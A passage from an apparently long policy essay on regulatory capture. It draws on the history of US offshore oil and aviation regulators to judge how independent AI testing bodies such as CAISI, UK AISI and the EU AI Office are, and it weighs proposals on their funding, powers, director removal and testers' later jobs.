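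The Interior Department's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, argues that two bureaus duplicated management and computer systems. It keeps revenue collection separate because of the old conflict of interest. It also says that reviews of the spill mainly blamed companies' operational failures, not the MMS's structure. That is accurate about the immediate causes, but the spill commission also concluded that combining leasing and safety had caused "a confusion of goals" and made the agency more open to outside pressure, as the Office of Rep. Jared Huffman's *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026) notes.

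Cruickshank thinks a combined agency could still regulate safety well if its leaders want it to. Burgum has said he wants more inspectors, but the two bureaus' staff had fallen from 1,500 to about 1,000, and the administration proposed a further cut to 874. After BSEE's top safety regulator in Alaska wrote publicly that his office was understaffed, the administration put him on leave.

Matt Giacona, the merged agency's first acting head, had lobbied for the offshore industry's trade association, according to E&E News' *House Dems request ethics probe of acting BOEM director*. In 2025, House Democrats accused him of working on matters he had lobbied on. By September 2026 he was due to leave for Halliburton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for oilfield services firm Halliburton*, which cited two unnamed industry sources.

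One interior secretary created the separate safety bureau by order, and another ended it the same way 15 years later. CAISSI is at least as easy to reorganise. Its testers may also have social ties to the industry like those the MMS inspectors had, since many AI researchers in government and at companies have been friends for years. But unlike MMS inspectors, who could shut down a platform if they found a dangerous fault, CAISSI testers have no power to shut anything down.

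### US aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also began with two jobs, to promote aviation and to keep it safe. Congress removed promotion from the FAA's mission in 1996, after an airliner crashed in Florida, but the agency's daily work remained tied to manufacturers. For decades it had let their employees check designs on its behalf, and from 2009 Boeing ran a unit of them. AirInsight quotes a description of these "authorized representatives" as Boeing employees with special permission to represent the FAA's interests. Boeing paid them and decided on their promotions.

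About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the unit, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people supervised them. The arrangement saved public money and used engineers who knew the aircraft well. Airliners became extremely safe while it was in place, so delegation doesn't always fail.

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings triggered it in October 2018 and March 2019, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

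The fullest account of what went wrong between Boeing and the FAA is a House Transportation Committee report, which the Democratic majority's staff wrote, according to the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). The staff found that Boeing had kept important information from the FAA. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees agreed not to describe MCAS as a new system outside the company, because doing so could bring more scrutiny and a requirement for simulator training. That requirement could have cost Boeing up to $400 million on its contract with Southwest Airlines alone, according to CBS News. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, said that Boeing gave the FAA a massive amount of data but never highlighted MCAS as new.

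The authorized representatives should have filled that gap. In some cases, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not tell the FAA, and the design didn't change enough, according to Business Jet Traveler. Pressure may help explain this. In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39% of the representatives who replied had perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*.

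More information would not have solved everything, because FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Those experts were public employees and were not paid by Boeing.

A partisan staff report warrants some caution, but an international panel of aviation regulators had already found in 2019 that the FAA had too few specialists overseeing Boeing. The panel also saw signs of undue pressure on the company's representatives. In January 2020, however, a committee appointed by the transportation secretary considered delegation effective and worth keeping. Stephen Dickson, then head of the FAA, told Congress that certification was "not broken" but could be better, Good Morning America reported.

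Congress kept delegation and tried to protect the people who do the delegated work. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 requires the FAA to approve individual representatives and gives them a right to speak to the agency directly. The Act also makes interference with their work punishable, requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, and restricts delegation for new and unusual features until the FAA has reviewed them.

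The act also set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit in a way that made retaliation harder, though managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings. In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing, partly because an employee had pressed a representative to approve a 737 MAX that the representative thought did not meet the standards. The representative had refused at first, and the FAA found out, so the safeguards worked better than in 2016, but representatives still faced pressure.

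In January 2024 a panel blew off a new 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it in place. The 2020 act had less bearing on this failure because it was one of manufacturing, not certification. Federal accident investigators blamed Boeing and criticised the FAA's oversight. The FAA limited production for a time and has been slow to certify later designs, with two versions of the MAX still waiting at the end of 2025. In September 2025 it again let Boeing issue some of the final safety certificates for individual aircraft, on alternate weeks. It had taken this task away for the MAX in 2019.

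Like Boeing's representatives, the internal teams in the White House Accord check the employer that decides their pay. The Accord's teams report to their company's board, whereas Boeing's representatives had a regulator to report to, and a law has protected them when they do so since 2020.

### How AI differs from the older industries

AI changes faster than any of these industries. Anthropic went through three versions of Mythos between April and September 2026. BSEE was still using its predecessor's investigation procedures more than four years after it opened, and that delay was a problem even in offshore oil, where platforms stay in place for decades. If an AI regulator took as long to update its procedures, companies would replace their models several times before it finished.

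Only six AI companies signed the Accord, while about 130 companies held oil leases in the Gulf. Having so few companies makes losing access to any one of them more damaging. It could also help the overseers, because a few dozen testers can watch six companies more closely than 55 inspectors can watch 3,000 platforms. Aviation is the closest match, with a single American manufacturer of large airliners, but its regulator still missed the danger of MCAS.

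Companies had more expertise than their regulators before AI, too. NISA and the offshore inspectors relied on industry for much of what they knew. The NRC, by contrast, inherited people who understood reactors because the US government had developed the technology. The bodies that test frontier AI models had no such staff to inherit, since private companies developed the models.

The largest difference between these regulators and the bodies that oversee AI is in their legal powers. Each of these regulators could stop a company from operating or refuse it a certificate, and some were still too lenient. Their failures show that legal powers don't prevent influence, but they are weak evidence about a body that has no such powers. TEPCO had more reason to influence NISA than an American AI developer has to influence CAISI, because TEPCO needed NISA's approval. The EU AI Office is the closest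 AI equivalent of the older regulators, but it has barely begun to use its powers.

| | US nuclear power | Japanese nuclear power | US offshore oil | US aviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before** | The AEC promoted and licensed reactors | NISA sat in the ministry that promoted nuclear power | The MMS leased seabed, collected revenue and inspected platforms | Boeing employees certified designs for the FAA |
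| **Separation** | A 1974 act created the NRC | A new authority in 2012, with a no-return rule | Separate revenue, leasing and safety offices by 2011 | None; a 2020 act kept delegation and protected the representatives |
| **Ties that survived** | Staff and a focus on licensing | Former METI officials in top posts; private meetings with METI | Local friendships, hiring from industry, old procedures | Boeing still pays the representatives |
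| **Documented result** | Inquiry found safety was not the first priority in 1979; stricter afterwards | Much tougher on individual plants; effect of the no-return rule unknown | Slow progress, all nine GAO recommendations met by 2021, leasing and safety merged again in 2026 | Pressure continued, but the FAA proposed fines for it in 2025 |
| **Closest AI likeness** | Moving CAISSI out of the Commerce Department | Testing bodies inside ministries that promote AI | A small body that officials can reorganise by order | Companies' internal safety teams under the Accord |

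## What makes a separated body independent in practice

In 1974 Congress created a nuclear regulator with its own statute, commissioners with fixed terms and the power to shut down a reactor. Even so, an inquiry five years later found it preoccupied with licensing. Political scientists have found similar gaps between law and practice at European regulators. They disagree about how much a statute protects a regulator from politicians, and there is less evidence that it protects a regulator from companies.

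### Independence on paper and in practice

The political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi built an index of how independent a regulator is on paper (Gilardi and Maggetti 2010, *The independence of regulatory authorities*). It covers the head's term of office and who can dismiss them, whether politicians can overturn decisions, who controls the money and staff, and what powers the regulator has. Across 16 countries and seven sectors, scores ranged from 0 to 0.83, with a median of 0.46. Energy, telecoms and finance regulators generally scored higher than food safety and environmental regulators, whose work is closer to AI testing.

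The index was designed to measure independence from politicians, so a regulator scores higher if its money comes from industry fees instead of the government. But industry fees could make a public body less independent of the companies it oversees, such as OpenAI and Google.

In 2007 Martino Maggetti compared independence in law with independence in practice at 16 finance, competition and telecoms regulators in ten Western European countries. The indicators of practice included how often people moved between the regulator and politics or industry, how often the regulator met with politicians or industry, and who influenced its budget. Maggetti used fuzzy-set analysis, which scores each regulator on how fully it has a given feature. If formal independence were necessary for actual independence, no regulator could score higher in practice than on paper, and if it were sufficient, none could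 score lower.

Maggetti concluded that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Germany's finance regulator and Sweden's competition authority were more independent of politicians than their statutes suggested, while Sweden's finance regulator and the Dutch telecoms regulator were less so. Formal independence accounted for only about 5% of the variation in actual independence, but with only 16 regulators in the sample, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

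Hanretty and Koop (2012) found in *Shall the law set them free?* that a regulator's formal independence in statute was an important predictor of its actual independence, as was the strength of the rule of law. They studied regulators in seven sectors and 17 countries, and used the turnover of agency heads as a sign of political control. One of their measures was how often a head left within six months of a change of government.

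Turnover of directors is a crude measure of independence, because a director can keep the job for years by doing what ministers want. It also can't detect influence from companies. The American testing centre still does badly on this measure. Its first director left about two weeks after a change of president, and NDTV reports that the next named director lasted less than a week and the one after that three months.

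Maggetti's study found that the regulators most independent from industry were those that took an active part in European networks of regulators, which gave them outside expertise and allies. Gilardi and Maggetti also argue that an agency can't serve both politicians and industry, so one that politicians control closely should be freer of industry. But close political control does little to protect an AI regulator from company influence when politicians and companies want the same thing, as they often did over state AI laws.

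Independence doesn't guarantee good regulation. Britain's Financial Services Authority was independent on paper and in practice, and had more than 2,500 staff. Critics still blamed its light-touch approach for failing to prevent the financial crisis.

A good reputation can protect an agency when the law doesn't. Hanretty and Koop cite a 2001 study by Daniel Carpenter, who traced the autonomy of some American agencies in the early twentieth century to their reputations among broad and diverse networks. An official who overrules such an agency has to explain the decision to all its supporters. UK AISI has some of this protection, since developers, journalists and members of parliament all know its work. The variety matters because an institute admired only by AI companies would have to keep those companies happy.

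Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a more direct check in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A public-interest group would see the same information as the regulator, join its negotiations with a company, and have the same right to go to court. The company would then have to win over two parties instead of one. Other groups could compete for the role, so a group that became too friendly with the company could be replaced.

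In AI testing, the group's representative would need security clearance and have to keep unreleased models secret, which would exclude many campaigners. The group might also have its own reasons to hide a finding, as the environmentalists do in Laffont and Tirole's model. But a safety researcher with a seat at CAISI would at least have known which reports the administration held back in 2026.

### Money, models and publication

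Secure funding protects a public body when a company complains about it to the politicians in charge. If a minister can't cut next year's budget after a call from the company, the body's director has less reason to avoid an unwelcome finding. A multi-year grant gives more protection than an annual one. In the United States, even a sum written into law may not be secure, because after authorising $20 million a year, Congress must still vote to provide the money. The drawback of secure funding is that a body keeps it even if its work is poor, at least until the grant runs out.

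A legal power to obtain models and records means the company no longer controls access, so a body like UK AISI could publish a fault without risking being refused access for its next test. Records matter because a tester who had only the model might never learn what was withheld, such as the other three tests in the invented case of the developer that handed over seven of its ten biological tests.

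Using these powers costs money because it involves lawyers and disputes. It can also make companies less forthcoming, because an engineer who would have mentioned an odd result in conversation may answer only the questions in a formal demand. Companies also have more reason to try to influence a body that can punish them.

The right to publish makes it harder for testers, directors or ministers to bury a finding. It also gives testers a career reason to be rigorous, because published work helps them build a reputation. For this to work, the body itself has to decide whether to publish. For example, a law could require it to publish a short summary of each test within 60 days, and let a minister delay the summary only by giving written reasons to a parliamentary committee. Testers could keep the details of an attack secret, though hackers might still learn from the summary which model to try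 first.

### Who can dismiss the director

A fixed term, with dismissal only for serious misconduct or neglect, would protect a director if a company complained to the White House. This has been much harder to arrange in the United States since the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and by statute the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service didn't fit his administration's priorities.

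On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 for Trump and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such protection. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who answers to the voters. In his view, officials who use that power must answer to the president, who must therefore be able to remove them. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that the Constitution has no provision on removal and that the ruling unsettled more than a century of practice.

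The decision probably reaches well beyond the FTC. *The End of the Independent Agency*, by the law firm Sidley, lists the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among agencies with a similar structure, so the main American example of a separated safety regulator has probably lost its protection too. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of the special history of central banking, which an AI regulator does not share.

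The Court left some room for removal protections at agencies that exercise no executive power. Sidley thinks Congress can probably still protect the heads of boards that only investigate and issue reports, such as the Chemical Safety Board. The Commerce Department's centre, which tests models but can't give orders, fits that description fairly well. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court treats issuing binding rules, deciding cases against private parties and suing them as executive power. Blocking a model's release would very likely count too, and demanding access to a model might.

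Congress may therefore be able to give AI testers a director protected from removal or strong powers, but probably not both. This is uncertain, because the Court did not say exactly what executive power includes. It also left open whether the president can directly remove officials whom a department head appoints, who probably include the testing centre's director.

According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress could also require Senate confirmation of members, a minimum number of members present before a commission acts, or more than a simple majority for some decisions. For example, a five-member AI commission might need four votes to withhold a test report. The president could fire the members who objected, but the commission would not have four votes again until the Senate confirmed replacements.

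Protection also has a drawback, which Roberts's argument about accountability helps explain. If a director with a seven-year term turned out to be incompetent or too close to a developer, voters could do nothing about it for years.

### Pay, shareholdings and later jobs

Higher pay would help a testing body recruit, but it would do less to reduce the temptation of a later job with a developer. Suppose Ana's testing centre raised her salary by $100,000 a year for three years. The gap between her government pay and the developer's offer would shrink from $3 million to $2.7 million. If leniency raised her chance of an offer by five percentage points, her expected gain from being lenient would fall only from $150,000 to $135,000. The same raise for 15 testers would cost $1.5 million a year, 15% of the $10 million that Congress gives the centre.

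Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. Interesting work and early access to models probably help attract such people, so a body that loses its access could also find it harder to recruit.

Making staff sell their shares removes a direct financial interest, and people who sell at a fair price lose only the chance of later gains. Finding a buyer for shares in a private company is harder. Testing agreements could require developers to buy back the shares of anyone who joins the testing body, at the price of the latest funding round. The company would then have no control over when its former employee could start testing its models.

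Limits on later jobs are more expensive, because they can cost a tester several times a government salary. A narrow rule might stop testers from joining a company for a year after they last tested its models. But a biology specialist may test the models of every leading developer, so the rule would bar that person from the whole frontier industry. If each tester covered only two or three companies, they could still join the others, but a centre with a few dozen staff may have only one or two specialists for each kind of risk, which could make the work hard to divide this way.

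The government could instead pay testers during the waiting period. A year at the higher research salary in CAISI's budget request would cost about $169,000 for each tester who left for a developer. That would replace their government salary but not the higher pay they would have earned at the developer, so the waiting period would still deter some recruits.

### Meeting records and a second opinion

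A public record of meetings would help an investigator establish whether a company made contact before a decision changed, which is part of any proof of capture, though it wouldn't stop anyone from lobbying an official. The record has to cover the body's superiors as well as its own staff. A complete log of CAISI's meetings in June 2026 would not have included the call about Fable from Amazon's chief executive to the treasury secretary.

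European rules on disclosing officials' meetings are ahead of American ones. A European Commission decision of December 2024 requires the Commission's managers to publish their meetings with lobbyists, and British transparency rules cover ministers and the most senior civil servants. The United States has no general duty of this kind for executive agencies. Keeping records of meetings takes little effort, but publishing them can discourage useful conversations. An engineer might not report a near miss if the meeting would be public the next day, so it seems sensible to publish the records some months later and leave out the technical content.

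A body with a source of expertise outside the company does not have to believe what the company tells it. This is probably why the networked regulators Maggetti studied did well. A network of AI testers already exists, since ten other countries have set up bodies like UK AISI. Several of them use its free testing software, Inspect, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Sharing software makes it easy for them to repeat each other's tests, but it could also lead them all to miss the same problems. A second opinion would therefore be more useful if some of them wrote their own tests.

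### How three AI bodies compare

The American testing centre meets very few of these conditions, while UK AISI and the EU AI Office have different strengths:

| Condition | US testing centre | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure money | No; $10 million for 2026, according to FedScoop | Partly; £360 million in backing, The Indian Express reports, but through a ministry | Partly; the Commission pays for about 145 staff, in Dagens PS's count |
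| Power to obtain models and records | None, Transformer reports | None to compel access to models, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri | Yes, under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act |
| Right to publish | No; the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, Transformer reports | In practice, as AISI's critical *Incident Report* shows | Untested; Mondaq describes only requests for information |
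| Protected appointments | No; the White House removed a director after four days, Transformer reports | Weak; it belongs to a ministry and had an interim director in 2025, according to Transformer | Weak; the EU Staff Regulations let the Commission reassign officials |
| Competitive pay | No; research posts at $144,000 or $169,000 in NIST's budget request | No, but it attracts top staff, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri | No; the EU Staff Regulations set fixed grades |
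| Limits on shares and later jobs | Some; sections 207 and 208 of Title 18 restrict conflicts and contacts | Some; British rules leave most staff to their department | Stronger; Article 16 of the Staff Regulations lets the Commission forbid a job |
| Meeting records | No general American duty to publish | British transparency rules cover ministers and top officials | The Commission's 2024 decision covers managers |
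| Second source of expertise | UK AISI, under an agreement that Transformer describes | The US centre and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, Transformer reports | A panel of 60 scientists, according to Verdict |

UK AISI has almost no legal independence, but it has money, a strong reputation and a record of publishing criticism. It looks like one of Maggetti's regulators that are more independent in practice than in law, although a less sympathetic minister could change that quickly. The EU AI Office, by contrast, has strong powers but has barely used them.

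Closeness to politicians can also give a testing body influence. Transformer reports that UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, so the institute's findings can reach the top of government without passing through several departments, as CAISI's had to during the dispute over Fable. But this also means that one of the people in charge of testing works directly for a politician who wants AI companies to invest in Britain.

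### The House bill and the Great American AI Act

The House Science Committee approved the bill that would write CAISI into law by 29 votes to none in June 2026, but Roll Call (2026) reported that it put off changes to the centre's funding. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, had offered an amendment to raise the centre's budget from $20 million to $100 million a year, then withdrew it. Transformer explains that a House rule kept the bill under a spending ceiling.

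The 16 June version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would fix some of that year's problems. The director would have a place in any White House process on AI policy and could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. The centre could hire up to 15 experts outside the normal pay scales, each paid no more than the vice president. It could also share information and exchange staff with similar bodies abroad, except those in hostile countries.

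The centre would still depend on the companies for access to models, because testing agreements would stay voluntary. The director could publish an evaluation, but not information from a developer without its consent. A developer might argue that this restriction covers anything testers learned from its unreleased model. The bill doesn't clearly settle the question, and a director who wanted access to another model might not want to argue about it.

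The same clause would stop federal and state governments from using the information to regulate the company's related activities. That would encourage companies to be candid, since telling CAISI about a fault could not lead directly to a fine. But if a company admitted in confidence that a safeguard didn't work, California could not use the admission against it. The director would also have to consult AI developers before publishing standards, but would not have to consult consumer groups or independent researchers.

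The bill would make CAISI harder to abolish by order, but it would do little to change whom the centre depends on. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term, and the bill would not clearly stop the secretary from ordering another halt to publication. The centre would also expire five years after the bill became law unless Congress renewed it, and its staff would know that developers would be lobbying Congress at the time.

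The draft Great American AI Act is more ambitious. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that its House sponsors released the nearly 270-page text two days after Trump's June executive order. The draft has almost no chance of passing in this Congress, according to Transformer, although lawmakers have tried to advance parts of it separately.

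Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes a draft bill that would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety plans, follow them, and hire a licensed auditor to check both the plans and the developers' compliance. CAISI would license the auditors and could revoke a licence for a serious lack of independence. The auditors would report to CAISI and could refer violations to the attorney general. Developers would also have to tell CAISI about critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if lives were at immediate risk.

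An auditor would still depend on its client for fees, but it would also have to satisfy a public body that could end its business. That is a clear improvement on the White House Accord, which has no licences and doesn't send the results to the government. But one provision would make auditors less accountable by protecting them from lawsuits over losses that a model caused after they had approved it. Some firms might refuse the work without that immunity, but lawsuits are also one of the few ways to make a careless auditor pay for a mistake.

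CAISI would have $100 million a year for three years and could charge fees to auditors and large developers. Compulsory fees are safer than voluntary payments, because a company can't withdraw them after a harsh report. The larger risk is political, because running a licensing system would probably count as executive power, so the president could insist on being able to dismiss the director. For three years, the draft would also override state laws aimed specifically at AI development. If CAISI became lenient during that time, there might be no state regulator to take its place.

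### An industry-led body on the FINRA model

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for the most capable AI models. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that American brokerages pay for and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. Developers would at first submit their models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before release in the United States. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that most of the board would be independent.

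*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed Hassabis's proposal, Sam Altman and Elon Musk praised it, and even David Sacks thought it better than direct government regulation. Three days after Hassabis published it, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations note. The Accord that six companies signed in September did not create a body of this kind.

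A private body could pay industry salaries and might hire quickly. Its board members might be harder for a president to dismiss than the head of a federal agency, although the SEC, which would supervise them, would probably be under presidential control after *Slaughter*.

But the leading developers would fund the body, and Hassabis also wants the private sector to supply most of its computing infrastructure and technical talent, according to SiliconANGLE. An independent majority on the board would help only if its members could find out what the staff had missed. That could be difficult if the companies supplied both the engineers and the computers.

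An AI oversight body would also depend more on each member than FINRA does. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so losing one would rarely threaten its budget. If six AI developers split a $100 million budget equally, each would provide nearly $17 million, and the body would lose a sixth of its income if one left. Membership would have to be compulsory to remove that threat, but Hassabis's plan starts with a voluntary stage. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told Kahn's readers that there should be a precise plan to move from voluntary to mandatory rules.

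FINRA's record is mixed. A former head of enforcement has said that its fines are so low that some large brokerages would rather pay them than follow the rules. FINRA gained the power to label risky brokerages "restricted", but labelled none in the first year. The consultancy SLCG counted at least 13 that should have qualified. SLCG advises firms in securities lawsuits, so it may have an interest in finding bad brokerages, but it based the count on public records.

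Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a model's release, while Altman prefers an international forum under American leadership. Amodei's agency would depend less on companies than the body Hassabis proposes. After *Slaughter*, though, the president could almost certainly fire the agency's head at will. A developer that couldn't persuade the agency could try the White House instead.

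### Keeping the experts while keeping a distance

Strict limits on which jobs testers can take after they leave could make the public less safe than the leniency they are meant to prevent. Suppose a body's 30 testers find 60 serious faults a year but play down 5% of them to please a future employer, so that they report 57 properly. A two-year ban on joining any developer stops this but leads ten testers to leave. If the other 20 work at the same rate, they find and properly report 40 faults a year.

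With ℓ for the share of findings lost to leniency and d for the share of testing capacity lost to the ban, the ban increases the number of proper reports only if

ℓ > d

In this example, the ban would be worthwhile only if the testers were softening more than a third of their findings. The calculation favors the testers because it treats all faults as equal. If the three softened reports concerned biological weapons, they might matter more than the other 57. But in that case it would be better to have a second team repeat the biological tests than to drive away a third of the staff.

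Nobody knows ℓ or d for a real AI testing body. Comparing internal results with published reports would give some idea of ℓ, and asking recruits which restrictions would make them decline an offer would give a rough estimate of d. Until someone does this, it seems better to begin with secure funding, control over publication and a record of meetings, which lose the body little expertise because they don't require testers to give up a later career.

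Distance from the companies has a similar drawback. Japan's nuclear regulator and the American offshore inspectors both lacked the expertise to challenge the industry, and reducing contact alone would not have given it to them. One answer is to do more work that needs no company's permission. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI help build a British industry of independent AI testers and do more research on how to verify claims about AI systems. That work would keep AISI useful if a developer withheld a model again, though it couldn't replace testing models before release.

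Testers who need a company's help with a strange result are better off recording it before they call the developer's engineer, because a persuasive explanation may otherwise keep it out of the record altogether. They can then add the engineer's explanation next to the original finding. The body learns just as much from the conversation, and a reviewer can later see whether it changed the report.
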